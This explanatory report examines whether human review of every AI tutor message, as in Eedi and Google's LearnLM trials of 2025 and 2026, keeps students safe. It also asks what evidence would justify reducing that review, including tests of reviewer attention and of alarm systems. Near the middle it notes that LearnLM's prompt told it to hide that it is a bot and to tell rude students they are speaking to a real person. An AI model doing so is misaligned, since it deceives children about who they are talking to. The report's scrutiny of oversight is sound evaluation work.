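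*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a UK trial in which human tutors read each AI message before a student saw it. With this kind of review, developers can learn about harmful replies without exposing children to them.

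## Human review of every message an AI tutor drafts

A school can also protect students by having a person read each message before it reaches them. The AI tutor drafts a reply, and a human tutor approves it, edits it or writes a new one. Staff in the Therabot trial, by contrast, corrected inappropriate replies after the chatbot had sent them.

Review also produces data. Each draft records what the AI would have told a real student, and the tutor's edits show what a professional thought was wrong with it. Researchers can use both to estimate how often the AI would fail without review. The estimate depends on how carefully the tutors read the drafts, and it covers only individual messages.

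### The LearnLM trial

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* tested this design with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools in May and June 2025. The students practised mathematics on a website run by Eedi, a British company. The AI was LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash trained further for teaching. Seventeen qualified teachers tutored the students, sometimes alone and sometimes by reviewing LearnLM's drafts.

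A student got help after choosing a wrong answer to the first multiple-choice question in a short unit. Eedi links each wrong option to a misconception, and LearnLM received this information along with the question. Its prompt included instructions to ask short guiding questions and not to give the answer.

The researchers randomised in two steps:

1. They assigned each student either to pre-written hints (91 students) or to live tutoring by text chat (74 students).
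2. Each time a student in the tutoring group needed help, the software chose at random between a human tutor working alone and LearnLM with a human reviewer. The chat looked the same either way.

In the second step, the same students received both kinds of tutoring, which made good use of a small sample but meant that the trial could not measure the effect of working with LearnLM for weeks. Some tutors said they had learned new ways of explaining things from LearnLM's drafts. If they used these methods when working alone, the trial would have understated any advantage LearnLM had.

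| Share of students who, after getting help, | Hints | Human tutor | LearnLM with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| corrected their answer | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Eedi announced that AI tutoring with human review outperforms human tutoring alone. This claim rests on the last row, where the difference was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM with review was better. The difference was less than 2 points on the other two measures.

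The next-topic figures also leave out students who did not start the next topic on the same day. They cover about 75% of sessions with a human tutor and 70% of those with LearnLM. This gap could be due to chance, but if LearnLM's sessions took longer, slower students may have run out of time more often, and leaving them out would inflate LearnLM's results.

The comparison with hints has a different weakness. Students who cancelled a tutoring session before it began got a hint instead, and the researchers counted them in the hints group. Students who avoid help may differ from those who accept it, so this comparison is no longer fully randomized. The cancellations do not affect the comparison between the two kinds of tutoring, because students cancelled without knowing which kind they would get.

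### What the tutors changed

Tutors sent 2,691 of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts (74.4%) without edits. They changed the other 926, usually by no more than a few words. Of these edits, 44.3% adjusted the pace of the conversation, 33.6% made a message clearer or more accurate, and 19.5% changed its tone.

Tutors made most of the pacing edits because LearnLM asked too many questions. After a student answered correctly, LearnLM would draft a question asking them to explain why, and the tutor would instead let them go back to the lesson. One tutor said that students "just got frustrated" and lost interest. A filter for harmful content would pass all of these drafts, so it could not replace this part of the tutors' work.

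After the trial, tutors checked the changed drafts for harmful or false content. They found no harmful content and five factual errors. LearnLM gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 in one case and inserted the Chinese word for "triangle" in another. The other three errors misstated details of the exercise or of what the student had said.

The count of five uses a narrow definition of error. Tutors made about 310 edits for clarity or accuracy, including one to a graph question that might well have baffled a student. Most of these drafts were presumably confusing rather than false, but a confusing question can also set a student back.

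The safety record covers 3,617 messages, not the more than 3,000 conversations that Craig Barton describes in Eedi's *AI in Education #7*. The main analysis includes only 467 sessions with LearnLM. The difference matters for judging rare harms because messages in the same conversation are not independent.

### Would LearnLM be safe without review?

No student in the trial used LearnLM without a reviewer, so the trial did not test whether AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own", although Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* takes the results to suggest that it can. The approval rate is also less reassuring for whole sessions than for single messages. If tutors had changed drafts at random, only about 9% of typical sessions, which had about eight drafts, would have had no edits (0.744⁸). The true share is probably higher, since edits are likely to cluster in difficult sessions, but the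 paper does not report it.

Tutors may also have approved drafts too readily. People who check a system that is usually right tend to pay less attention over time, and these tutors often had several students waiting. The later check covered only drafts that tutors had changed, so it could not find false statements in drafts they had approved unchanged. All five known errors are therefore ones that tutors caught, and the trial provides no estimate of how many they missed.

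The check was also not independent. The tutors who had supervised LearnLM judged its safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another Google model, did the initial sorting of the edits, and members of the research team, from Google and Eedi, then reviewed the results.

Edits also changed the rest of the conversation, because the student replied to the corrected message and LearnLM's next draft followed from that reply. Without a reviewer, a student might have given a confused answer to a confusing question, and LearnLM might then have added to the confusion. Edited sessions don't show whether this would have happened, and replays of past conversations have the same limitation. Sessions in which the tutor changed nothing are the best guide to how LearnLM would behave alone, but they were probably also the easiest.

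Even if the tutors had noticed every harmful draft, 3,617 drafts would be too few to rule out rare harm. By the rule of three, as many as 1 in 1,200 drafts could be harmful, or as many as about 1 in 156 sessions could include a harmful draft.

Some dangers may not have come up in the trial. LearnLM's published prompt has no instructions for a student who mentions abuse or self-harm. If a student goes off topic, the model is supposed to acknowledge their concerns and then steer them back to the lesson. This gap matters less when a tutor reads every message. The prompt also includes an instruction not to reveal that LearnLM is a bot, and a suggestion to tell rude students that they are "speaking to a real person". That would be a lie if no one reviewed the messages, but it was arguably half true while a tutor approved each one, and students had agreed to take part knowing that tutors might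 use AI.

Stanford's National Student Support Accelerator is more cautious than SCALE. *Research on AI Tutoring* advises schools to prioritise AI that supports human tutors, because there is not yet enough evidence that AI tutoring delivered directly to students is effective. One such tool, Tutor CoPilot, offers human tutors three possible replies to choose from or edit. Stanford SCALE reports that in a trial with 1,000 elementary school students, the tool raised the share who mastered a topic by four percentage points, and by up to nine among students with weaker or less experienced tutors. This is good evidence for giving tutors suggestions, but it does not show what students would learn from the suggestions alone.

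### The 2026 trial

Eedi and Google DeepMind began a larger trial in April 2026. Eedi's *Launched* describes 1,525 students at ten UK schools in four groups:

- pre-recorded videos and practice questions
- an AI tutor that knew the question and the student's likely misconception
- the same AI tutor with added information about the student's past work
- a human tutor working alone

The trial was a better test of learning than the 2025 one. But in both AI groups, a human tutor again reviewed every message before the student saw it, so the trial was no closer to unsupervised use.

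Each student stayed in one group throughout, so the researchers could measure effects that build up over time. But the tutors moved between groups from day to day, according to Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), so they could carry ideas from the AI's drafts into their own tutoring.

The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) reports results for 1,179 students. After getting help, students with any kind of tutor correctly answered 56% to 58% of similar questions on the same topic, compared with 43% for those with videos and practice. The AI tutor did about as well as the human tutors. The article contrasts this with LearnLM's lead in 2025, but that lead was on questions about the next topic.

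The main outcome was the score on Star Maths, a standardised test that 916 students took before and after the trial. Students with the AI tutor scored about the same as those with videos and practice, and students with human tutors scored slightly lower. According to the article, this is probably because tutored students covered less material in more depth. The extra information about each student made little difference.

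The trial could easily have missed a small benefit. It was designed to have only a 58.6% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the two AI groups, and the gain from Khan Academy in Tennessee was smaller than that. Ten weeks may also be too short to see a benefit. When Eedi tested its website without AI tutoring in an earlier trial, it found no clear effect after six months but a gain of 0.17 standard deviations after a year.

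The average may also hide harm to some students. Tutored girls did slightly better on Star Maths than girls with videos and practice, while tutored boys did worse than boys with videos and practice, especially when the tutors were human. The researchers consider this finding tentative, but suggest that some boys may have taken a conversation after every mistake as a sign of failure. If so, approving each message would not help, because the problem would be starting the conversation at all.

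### The move to less supervision

Reviewing every message is expensive. After the 2025 trial, the researchers ran a simulation in which six tutors worked while six others played students. With LearnLM's drafts, a tutor could handle 3.5 conversations at once instead of 2.3, and the estimated cost per session fell from £1.00 to £0.86. LearnLM accounted for less than half a penny of the £0.86, so a company that removed the reviewer would save nearly the whole cost. Bibi Groot, Eedi's chief impact officer, told The 74 that having experts monitor the AI is "not a scalable solution".

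Eedi has already started to reduce review. In a trial that began in September 2026, the AI talks directly to students. *Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026) describes a plan to include about 15,000 students at 28 UK schools, with whole year groups randomly assigned to Eedi or their usual lessons. A human tutor joins when a student asks for help. The 74 reports that humans also step in if a conversation goes badly wrong, which requires a person or an automated system to detect the problem.

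This trial will test whether the less supervised product improves mathematics scores. It will not show the effect of removing review, because no group has an AI tutor with every message reviewed. Its registered outcomes are test scores, students' beliefs about mathematics and teachers' experience. They do not include harmful or false messages, but Eedi could still count these by having people read a random sample of conversations. Eedi's planned US trial keeps human supervision, according to its *Announcing the first US RCT of our constrained AI Tutor with Accelerate*.

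### What would justify reducing review

Eedi could first ask teachers who had no part in the trial to review the 2,691 drafts that tutors approved, mixed with some that tutors changed, without telling them which were which. This would show how many errors the tutors had let through. Researchers could also add faulty drafts to sessions in which adults play the students. If tutors caught all of 60 planted faults, they would probably miss fewer than 5% of similar ones.

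A next trial could change the reviewers' instructions. In the 2025 trial, tutors revised each draft until they would have been happy to send it themselves. If they instead stopped only harmful or false messages, the AI would have to continue the conversation after its own clumsy questions, and students would keep the most important protection. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions contain a harmful draft, tutors would need to review about 30,000 sessions and find none. At the speed and cost in the simulation, that would take about 730 hours and £26,000, which is affordable for a company planning to reach many thousands of children.

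Any system that decides when to call a human needs its own test. Eedi could run it silently on fully reviewed sessions and compare its alarms with the tutors' decisions. Since tutors found no harmful drafts in 2025, researchers would have to write most of the dangerous examples themselves, including messages in which students hint at abuse or self-harm.

Finally, Eedi could randomly assign sessions to full review or to review only when the system raises an alarm. The researchers would need about 1,450 sessions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 66% to 61% in the share of students who succeed on the next topic. The 2025 trial had 328 sessions with LearnLM.
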